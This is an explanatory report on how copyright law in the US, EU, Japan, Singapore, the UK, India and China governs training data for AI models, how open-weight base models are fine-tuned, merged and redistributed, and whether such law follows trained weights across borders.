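# Training-data law and the open-weight base models the world builds on

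## Base models, their derivatives and the copying involved in training

A base model is a trained AI model that another developer uses as the starting point for their own. Most organisations that want a customised language model (a model that reads and writes text) work this way because training one from scratch costs far more than they can spend. The few developers who do train from scratch copy enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and countries disagree about when they may do so without permission. These legal differences may affect which base models developers release, which ones the rest of the world adopts, and therefore what ends up in products built far from where the training took place. They may also have very little effect. Judging which is the case requires some knowledge of how developers make models and where in the process they copy text.

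### Pretraining, post-training and open weights

A language model consists of a mathematical structure and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. After "There are few", the adjustment raises the probability of "people", and the process repeats through the passage. Formally, the developer minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.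 This formula does not distinguish learning how English works from memorising a particular page, which matters for copyright.

A pretrained checkpoint continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information, but it makes a poor assistant. Producing one takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations train their own base models because doing so requires so much money and hardware.

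Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers show it examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), or reward some outputs and penalise others based on human ratings or automatic checks (reinforcement learning). This stage needs less computing power and more human labour than pre-training. Fine-tuning also means any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, whoever does it. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that these labels can mislead, since training can stop at any point and resume with different data, a different objective or a different company. Perplexity and Nvidia, for instance, both trained Meta's Llama 3 models further to make their own products.

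The meaning of "base model" also varies. The safety report uses it for the raw pretrained checkpoint. Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing open models, uses it for whatever model a developer started from, and the example in its *Hub documentation* is Zephyr, a chat model that is itself a fine-tune. The wider sense fits practice better. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced the lineage of 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and found that the instruction-tuned version had the most connections. A developer who starts from that version inherits Alibaba's post-training choices as well as its pretraining.

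An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to the developer's servers. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which under the usual definition also requires information about the training data. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that decisions made at training time therefore cannot be revised after release.

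### How a firm adapts a model it did not train

Suppose a furniture retailer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. It has a few thousand past conversations and one engineer, which is not enough to pretrain a model. The engineer instead downloads an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and fine-tunes it on those conversations. She does not need Alibaba's training data. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (Creative Commons, 2026) explains that fine-tuning works on a small dataset without the original one. The result is a derivative, meaning a model made from a base model's weights. Derivatives are very common. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports over 1.5 million models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 added each month.

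Hugging Face recognises four relations between a derivative and its base, and they cover most of what the engineer could do.

She could fine-tune the whole model by continuing the training and allowing every weight to change. This produces a complete new set of eight billion weights, most of them probably close to their old values.

She would more likely train an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each large weight matrix W stays frozen and she trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is multiplied by a scaling factor s and added as a correction: W′ = W + sBA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 needs only 131,072, under one per cent as many. She can keep the adapter as a separate file and run it beside the base model, or merge it permanently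 into the base weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes variants of both. The adapter is useless without the weights it corrects.

Merging requires no further training. A developer averages the weights of two or more existing models, number by number, in the hope of combining their strengths. Simple averaging works only if the models have the same structure, so they usually derive from the same earlier model. The *Atlas* paper found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among image-recognition and other vision models.

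Developers also compress models, mostly by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The retailer's model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about four gigabytes at four bits, which an ordinary office computer can handle. The compressed model behaves slightly differently from the original, but its developer has added no new data and has usually not tried to change how it behaves.

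Different groups often perform these operations in sequence, each working on the previous group's output. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found intermediaries who only repackage, quantise and adapt other people's models. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. The retailer may well get its "Qwen" from one of them rather than from Alibaba's page.

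Distillation differs from all four because the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" without copying the teacher's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its large R1 model to generate worked reasoning, then fine-tuned smaller models on that text. The student's weights derive from its base model, which can come from a different company than the teacher, so a family tree that records only weights omits the teacher. Developers can also distill a closed model, since they need access only to its outputs.

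### Six acts that the law may treat as copying

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, along with some related rights. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes generative AI as a supply chain of eight stages, from the making of creative works to the later adjustment of a finished model, and stresses that different companies may run different stages. Six acts along that chain matter here. An act that counts as copying is lawful if the person doing it has permission or an exception applies, and the exceptions vary by country.

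1. *Collecting works.* The developer downloads web pages, books, code and images, or takes a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Some developers have used pirate libraries.
2. *Storing a corpus.* Staff convert the files to other formats, filter them, remove duplicates, combine them with other sets and often keep the result for future projects. Each step makes further copies.
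3. *Training.* The developer moves the corpus to fast storage and loads passages into memory in batches. Whether those last, very brief copies endure long enough to count is uncertain in US law.
4. *Holding memorised text in weights.* If a model can reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, the weights may themselves contain a copy of it.
5. *Distributing weights.* Anyone who uploads, mirrors or downloads such weights may be copying the memorised passages again.
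6. *Producing output.* A model in use may generate text that is identical or very similar to a protected work.

Alibaba collected and stored the data and trained the retailer's base model. The retailer repeats those three acts on a much smaller scale with its own transcripts, to which it probably has a better claim. Its main exposure comes from the last three acts, where it handles weights and publishes answers that depend on choices it had no part in. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue more generally that one actor's decisions can affect the copyright liability of another actor far away in the supply chain.

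Memorisation is the contested item on the list. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that weights are just large strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships, while news publishers pointed to models that emit near-identical passages. Cooper and Grimmelmann seem right that the patterns a model learns can be abstract or extremely specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised text itself. The Office took a similar view. It considers that copying a model's weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question, but that people who took no part in the training can then infringe too. Creative Commons calls memorisation generally uncommon. The Office cites a study in which an open model, GPT-J, had memorised at least one per cent of its corpus, which held over 200 million documents, so even uncommon memorisation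 can involve a lot of text.

Personal data enters at many of the same points but falls under a different body of law. Scraped pages name people and describe their lives, and some developers also train on what their own users write. OpenAI, for example, uses ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Developers can filter out some of this data before training. The retailer adds more when it fine-tunes the model on its transcripts, which are full of names, addresses and complaints, and this carries the same risk of memorisation. Customers type more into the deployed model every day. Open weights help in one respect, because the retailer can run the model on its own machines without sending those conversations to anyone else.

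### What the retailer can see of its base

The engineer has all eight billion of the model's weights. She can inspect them and test the model on any question, but the weights include no list of the training sources, and her tests cover only the questions she thought to ask.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, note that Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Other developers set narrower terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users. None of these licences settles whether the developer was entitled to copy the training data.

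The retailer probably also has a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model, but cards are voluntary. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* encourages developers to write one but does not require it, and lets them leave sections out. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that cards grow shorter and more formulaic from parent to derivative, while licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft terms require adapted versions to carry the same licence). If the retailer downloads a derivative made by a third party, the licence listed on its page may therefore be broader than the one the original developer granted.

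She normally cannot see the corpus, the rules for filtering it or the post-training data, so she cannot check whether the corpus included pirated books, whether someone removed texts on certain subjects, or which answers the raters rewarded. Developers outside China are secretive too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that companies disclose least about training data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the whole industry opaque on these subjects and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent by 2025. Researchers who want to show that a copyright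 rule changed a corpus also have to do so mostly without seeing the corpus.

### The hypothesis, link by link

The idea that copyright law steers the world towards certain base models, and so towards their tendencies and defects, combines four successive claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Law to data | Copyright law affects which data developers use. | Developers under stricter rules leave out or pay for works that others copy freely, and they do so because of the law. The rules also reach the place where training happens. |
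| Data to models | Data and legal risk affect which open-weight models exist, and on what terms. | Developers cancel, delay, restrict or move releases for legal reasons, or legal limits on data make some models noticeably worse. |
| Models to adoption | Those differences affect which base models downstream developers choose. | Developers pick a base for qualities or terms that trace back to the law, and would have chosen differently under other rules. |
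| Adoption to traits | Widespread use of a base spreads its traits. | Values, refusals, hidden behaviour or memorised text survive fine-tuning, merging and compression often enough to matter. |

The link from models to adoption has the most rival explanations. The retailer's engineer might choose Qwen because it comes in a convenient size, handles Polish well or costs little to run, without ever considering copyright. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly attribute the early appeal of DeepSeek's models to their being free to adapt, cheap to deploy and good enough. A law could still have contributed to those qualities, but showing that it did would take more evidence than download counts.

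The causal argument about law is sound only if the first three claims are all true. The claim about inherited traits doesn't depend on them, because the retailer's assistant carries whatever traits survive from Qwen's weights, regardless of why the engineer chose those weights.

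## What copyright law allows developers to train on, by jurisdiction

Suppose a developer has gathered four sets of text for pretraining: novels it bought and scanned, news articles from open websites, news articles from sites whose owners have posted a machine-readable refusal, and several million books from a shadow library, a website that gives away pirated copies. Training on the bought novels is probably lawful in the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, probably unlawful for a company in the United Kingdom, and unsettled in India and China. These jurisdictions group differently for the refused articles, and differently again for the pirated books, so it is hard to call any of them simply permissive or strict.

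### United States

US copyright law has no exception written for AI training, so the developer has to rely on fair use. A court weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of standing in for it;
2. the nature of the work, with novels getting more protection than factual writing;
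3. how much of the work the developer copied, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work.

In the United States, a developer claiming fair use carries the burden of proof, and no single factor is decisive. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that training does not automatically qualify as fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco then ruled for AI companies on training within days of each other in June 2025, for reasons that are hard to reconcile.

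In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use. Anthropic had built its library by buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, and by downloading more than seven million pirated copies. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent general-purpose library was not fair, whatever Anthropic later did with some of them. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave users infringing text, and Alsup indicated that such a claim would have made it a different case.

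*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned Llama, an open-weight family, and Meta too had taken books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training transformative and treated the downloading as part of the same fair use because its purpose was training. He left for later a claim that Meta had also uploaded books to other people through file-sharing software. But he ruled for Meta because the authors' evidence was thin. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books and so weaken the incentive to write them. The thirteen authors had barely argued this point. Alsup had dismissed the same theory by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, a comparison Chhabria thought inapt.

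Pirated books are therefore the hard case for a US developer. One judge would let a jury award damages for the pirated library, while the other excused the downloads on the record before him. Anthropic settled before that disagreement was resolved, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion to a class of rightsholders, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The class covered roughly 480,000 books, so the payment is about $3,000 per book. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum reserved for wilful infringement, so a jury could in theory have awarded over $70 billion. The settlement sets no precedent, covers only past conduct, and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

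The first appellate ruling came from an older and narrower dispute. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, refused it a licence, and Ross trained its tool on memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. The trial court rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) highlighted the court's reasoning on the fourth fair-use factor, that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm, because an owner could then defeat any fair-use defence by offering to license the use in question.

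On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the judgment against Ross, holding that the headnotes are copyrightable. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were badly wrong on this point. Its objection concerns merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling is the first of its kind, but it matters less to developers of language models than that suggests. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and it distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had pointed out before the ruling that Ross's product generated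 no text of its own. The decision also binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the suits over language models are in California and New York.

As of late 2026, a developer in the United States has the strongest fair-use case when it trains on lawfully acquired copies, its model does not reproduce them, and its product does not compete with the works' owners. A website owner's refusal to allow training has no special status in the fair-use test. Federal law imposes no general duty to disclose training data, but California has required a short public summary since January 2026.

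### European Union

The EU settled more of this in advance, in its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. It requires member states to create two copyright exceptions for the copying that mining involves.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers. They also need lawful access, and they may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can opt out of Article 4 by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web must be machine-readable.

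Our developer may train on the novels it bought and on articles from sites that have not posted a refusal. It needs a licence to train on articles from sites that have posted one, which is the clearest difference from the United States.

The law is less clear on what counts as a valid refusal. The directive's preamble, quoted in Slaughter and May's guidance, lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means, though terms and conditions are ordinary prose. A photographer tested this in Germany against LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a huge public dataset of links to images with captions. The photographer lost on appeal in the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg, in part because the court did not accept that software in 2021 could read a reservation written in natural language (the ruling is discussed in Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2*,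 2026). The answer might well differ for a crawler that runs on a language model.

Most site owners use robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. It applies to a website rather than a work, so a novelist can put the file on her own site, but it won't cover a forum where someone else has pasted her chapters. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a European Commission consultation, says that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that crawlers disregard existing tools, and it proposes an EU register. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, also supports standardised reservations, and defends the opt-out as better for AI developers than having to license each work. In early November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were preparing to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, which should reduce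 the confusion somewhat.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds two duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, including large language models. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the training content that is "sufficiently detailed". Under the Commission's template for the summary, companies must identify the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains (for a large company, the top ten per cent by volume of content), but they need not list individual works.

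Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from either of these duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, and it can fine developers up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

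Kochetkov (2026) argues in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that the summary is of limited use to authors. Rightsholders cannot inspect a training corpus, so the summary is their only routine source of information, but it is more useful to a regulator checking paperwork than to an author who wants to know whether a company copied her book. A developer that ignored reservations on smaller websites could publish an accurate summary and still go unnoticed.

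### What the Advocate General said about training

Whether Article 4 covers generative AI at all has been disputed. The legislature adopted it in 2019, before chatbots were a commercial product, and a model that writes news stories does more than report correlations. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions do not cover everything developers do without a licence. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* holds that training may involve reproduction, and that a model whose output replaces the originals should have more trouble qualifying for an exception. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues nearly the opposite, that training encodes statistical patterns and does not in itself reproduce anything, and that even if it did, Article 4 would cover it where no valid opt-out exists.

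The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had facts poorly suited to settling what developers may train on. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the evidence was one chatbot answer about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and that several details in the answer appeared nowhere in the company's article. Like Company also relied only on the press publishers' right, a separate and newer right over the online use of news publications, and told the court that it claimed no copyright in the articles.

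Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in the case on 3 November 2026, recommending that the Court decline to answer the training questions. An Advocate General advises the judges before they decide, and they often follow the advice but need not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the opinion, gives his two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use this right covers.

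Szpunar (2026) still answers the questions in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, for completeness. He reasons that training involves acts of reproduction, contrary to Bonadio's main argument, but that the mining exception generally permits them. He also finds the exception compatible with the three-step test, a rule of international and EU law that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Critics of the broad reading had relied heavily on that test.

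Szpunar's permission has limits, which Cornelißen (2026) sets out in *EuGH-Gutachten*. A developer may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection, and it must respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts reservations made through robots.txt or Google-Extended, the setting that lets a site refuse AI training by Google specifically. He would even accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it, which would make refusing easier than it was in the LAION case. He points rightsholders to the AI Act's summary of training content to check whether a developer has complied, but that summary has the weaknesses Kochetkov describes.

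On this reading, EU law lets the developer train on the novels it bought and the unreserved articles, but not on the reserved articles or the shadow library. This is the clearest statement yet from anyone at the Court, but it has little authority. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will not rule on training at all. Developers would then have to wait for another case, with a claimant who owns the copyright in a work and can show that a company trained on it. Some specialists may welcome the delay, since *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged the Court to be cautious with this reference.

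### Japan and Singapore

Japan has gone furthest in permitting training by statute. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work, by any method and to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Extracting statistical regularities from a million novels meets that condition. The article applies to companies as well as universities, has no opt-out and does not require lawful access. The one general exception is for uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

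Under guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published in March 2024, the proviso to the country's copyright exception limits developers more than summaries of the law tend to suggest. If a publisher sells a database for machine analysis and blocks crawlers from the same material, a developer who scrapes it anyway may fall outside the exception, so blocking crawlers has some indirect legal effect. A developer who fine-tunes a model to reproduce the expression in one illustrator's pictures loses the exception, because the purpose is then partly enjoyment of the work as well as technical. The agency also warns that a company that knowingly collects from pirate sites is more likely to be held liable for infringing output later. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the best-known Japanese suits, which the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi brought against the AI search company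 Perplexity in August 2025, concern articles it fetched to answer users' questions, not training.

Singapore's rule is nearly as broad and much more specific. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", and the Act's definition includes using a work as an example to improve how a program functions, which describes training quite well. The developer must:

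- make the copy only for that analysis, or to prepare the work for it;
- have lawful access, so getting round a paywall disqualifies it;
- not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify results or for collaborative research;
- not use a source that it knows to be infringing, or, where the source is a flagrantly infringing website, one that it ought to have recognised as such.

Singapore law voids contract terms that try to exclude the permission. A "no AI training" clause in the terms of a publicly readable website therefore has no effect there, though under Szpunar's view it might be a valid reservation in the EU. The restriction on supply lets a company train on its corpus but not publish it, so a developer in Singapore who wanted to release training data as well as weights would need another defence for the data. Singapore also has a general fair-use provision, modelled on the American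 one, that a developer could turn to if it failed one of these conditions.

### The United Kingdom and India

The UK's exception is narrow. Since 2014, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has allowed a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Contracts cannot override the exception. It does not cover a company training a model for sale, even on novels the company has bought. In December 2024 the government consulted on an EU-style exception with an opt-out, which the creative industries strongly opposed, and it has not legislated. The courts have not settled whether training infringes copyright, and *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the best-known British case, ended without a ruling on that question.

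India's current law gives commercial developers little legal basis for training on copyrighted work. It permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes, including private research, criticism and the reporting of current events. In a suit that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in November 2024, the Delhi High Court is considering whether training fits any of these purposes.

An Indian government committee proposed a different solution in December 2025. Developers would get an automatic licence to train on any work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. Developers who commercialise their models would pay a share of revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, to a central organisation that would distribute it to creators. The developer could use the bought novels and the openly accessible articles, even if their owners had reserved their rights, but not the shadow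 library. The software industry association NASSCOM dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

Under the proposal, which has not been adopted, developers would no longer have to find each rightsholder, a step that makes ordinary licensing unworkable at the scale of pretraining. Authors would lose the power to refuse, which many value more than a small royalty. The central organisation would also have to divide one payment among millions of works, even though nobody can measure how much each contributed to a model.

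### China

China's copyright statute is stricter than its reputation suggests. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, including personal study and copying small quantities for teaching or scientific research, but it does not list text and data mining. The 2020 revision added an item for other circumstances, but it covers only those provided for in another law or administrative regulation, so Chinese courts have less room than American courts to recognise new exceptions. On the text alone, a company that copies whole books for commercial pretraining has no obvious defence.

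China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property rights. Because the rule covers base models, it also places a duty, at least on paper, on developers who build on someone else's model. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that research or develop the technology without offering such a service. An accompanying technical standard tells providers to check their training data for infringement before using it and encourages them to publish a summary of the parts that involve intellectual property. Regulators have focused far more on the Measures' rules about what a model may generate.

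The belief that China is permissive comes from what courts and officials have done with these texts. Most of the leading judgments concern output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a website operator liable because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the operator to block such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), but refused to order Ultraman images removed from the training data, because the operator had bought access to someone else's model and had not trained it.

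The courts in Hangzhou decided a second Ultraman case later that year, this time against a platform where users trained and shared LoRA adapters. They held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, because it should have noticed the purpose of a popular adapter for such a famous character, and awarded 30,000 yuan. They also said judges should be comparatively lenient about the data used in training and stricter about what a model produces and how people use it. Four illustrators have sued the social media company Xiaohongshu in a case that directly challenges the training of its image generator. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024 and had not decided it more than a year later.

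A Chinese developer with our four lots of text therefore has weak legal cover for all of them but has had little reason to worry about any. A Japanese developer, by contrast, has a statute to rely on. China's tolerance can end with one judgment from a higher court or one change of official policy, and it does not protect a company in another country's courts. It may still affect what companies put in a corpus as much as a written exception would, because a developer deciding whether to use a pirated library presumably considers the likely consequences as well as the law.

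### Convergence or divergence

In *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (2024), the law professors Matthew Sag and Peter Yu argue that national laws are converging. Countries with very different traditions now treat text and data mining as potentially valuable while keeping some protection for copyright owners. Kochetkov summarises the causes they propose. Copyright everywhere protects expression but not ideas or facts, and training mostly extracts ideas and facts. Governments also compete for AI investment and do not want to drive it abroad. And legislators look at what other countries have done when they reform their own laws.

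Carlini and colleagues (2026), whom Kochetkov also cites, say that the EU and the United States are diverging sharply, with the EU relying on a statutory exception and the United States on case-by-case litigation. Kochetkov leans toward this view as well. EU providers have uniform duties that they must document in advance, whereas US developers get precise but fragmentary rules, and only after someone has sued.

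Both accounts are right about what they compare. Sag and Yu look mainly at results, and the past two years have supported them. Alsup and Szpunar started from entirely different law, and both concluded that a company may train on lawfully obtained works but may not take works from a pirate library. Singapore's Parliament had put much the same rule into a statute in 2021. The divergence thesis concerns procedure and who decides, where the differences are wide and may be growing. A European copyright owner can remove a web page from lawful training by adding a line to a file. An American owner has to sue and prove market harm, and an Indian owner may soon be unable to refuse at all. The UK and China don't fit either account well, because neither country has yet adopted an exception that covers commercial training.

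If copyright law has changed what goes into training corpora, the effect should appear in two kinds of material. One is web pages with machine-readable reservations of rights, which EU law excludes and US, Japanese and Singaporean law mostly does not. The other is pirated books, for which the rules differ less between jurisdictions than the consequences do. The only payment on the scale of a large developer's budget came from a case in the United States, which has no statute on training, and the judge in that case had just ruled that training itself was fair use.

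| Jurisdiction | Rule | Conditions | Opt-out | Disclosure duty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use; no training statute | Four factors, case by case; lawful sources much safer | None | No general federal duty; short summary in California | $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement; ROSS lost on appeal; Meta won on a thin record |
| European Union | Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 directive | Lawful access; copies kept only as long as needed | Yes under Article 4; none for scientific research | Copyright policy and public summary, including for open models | National rulings; *Like Company* judgment pending; AI Act fines possible since August 2026 |
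| Japan | Article 30-4 | No purpose of enjoyment; no unreasonable prejudice to the owner | None in the statute; some indirect effect under guidance | None specific to training | No leading ruling on training |
| Singapore | Section 244, with fair use as a fallback | Lawful access; no knowingly infringing source; no onward supply of copies | None; contrary contract terms are void | None specific to training | No leading ruling on training |
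| United Kingdom | Section 29A | Lawful access; non-commercial research only | None; contrary contract terms are void | None specific to training | *Getty* ended without a ruling on training |
| India | Fair dealing now; mandatory paid licence proposed | Proposal: lawful access and a share of revenue | Proposal: none | None specific to training | *ANI v OpenAI* in the Delhi High Court |
| China | No mining exception; 2023 Interim Measures | Lawful sources; no infringement of intellectual property | Not applicable, since no exception exists | Summary encouraged by a technical standard | Small awards over output; lenient remarks on training |

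## Whether copyright law follows a trained model across borders

A developer in Osaka may train a model on news articles that a developer in Hamburg would have to license. If a Hamburg company can then lawfully download the Osaka model, the stricter European rule mainly affects where training happens. If it can't, German firms have a legal reason to avoid certain base models. Copyright law can therefore influence the choice of base model only if it still applies after the weights cross a border, which courts have only begun to consider.

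### Training abroad and importing the result

In *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024), the lawyer Mattias Rättzén argues that developers can escape strict copyright law by choosing where to train. The argument has five steps:

1. Training requires copying works, which some countries permit without a licence and others do not.
2. Copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs only acts done in that country, so British law does not apply to a copy made in Japan.
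3. Developers can choose the country, because they can move datasets and computing work almost anywhere with little difficulty.
4. A developer can therefore do all its copying where the law allows it, and infringe nobody's rights.
5. It can then offer the finished model in stricter countries. Customers there receive the weights and never touch the training data.

Rättzén calls this a loophole in the international copyright system and compares it with a problem that patent law solved decades ago. The owner of a patented manufacturing process can often block imports of goods made abroad by that process. Rättzén suggests that a similar rule for AI models may require revising the copyright treaties.

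The fifth step is the weakest because it depends on the weights containing no copies of the works. The third is stronger, but in 2024 Rättzén had not yet seen any developer relocate for this reason. OpenAI had warned the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to a country with laxer rules, but a lobbying document is weak evidence of a plan to move.

The closest documented case to relocation is Stability AI, a British company that trained its image generator on Amazon's servers outside the UK. It is a poor example, since a company might rent those servers for their computing power without thinking about copyright. The largest developers are American or Chinese, and no court in either country has stopped them from training at home. Even if no company relocates, strict laws may discourage companies from starting to train in the UK.

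### Recital 106 of the EU AI Act

The EU has tried to close the loophole by regulating access to its market. Under Recital 106 in the AI Act's preamble, model providers should meet the Act's duty to respect opt-outs "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training models under lower copyright standards elsewhere. On this reading, the Osaka developer must honour a German newspaper's opt-out if it wants to offer its model in Germany, even though Japanese law let the developer ignore it.

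A recital probably cannot achieve this. Recitals explain why the legislature adopted a law and help courts interpret its articles, but they are not binding on their own. The article itself requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Osaka, so the developer could argue that its policy has nothing to cover. The Commission could reply that the article expressly mentions opt-outs, and that a duty confined to training inside the EU would miss most of the large models offered there. Both readings are defensible, and the Court of Justice has not yet had to choose between them.

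Rättzén treats the EU as having already extended its opt-out rule abroad, and worries that if other countries do the same, a developer could face conflicting rules about a single training run. Brazil has indicated that it intends to follow the EU.

Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief whose research Meta and Google supported, sees a more basic problem in how the Act combines private and public law. Copyright is private law, which gives authors rights they can enforce in court themselves, while the AI Act is public law, closer to product safety regulation, and does not change how copyright is enforced. If the Osaka developer ignores opt-outs, the Commission may be able to fine it, but the copying in Osaka does not become an infringement and the newspaper gains no claim for damages. Quintais also notes that these duties apply only to model providers,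 so they do not bind a separate organisation that scrapes the web and compiles the dataset.

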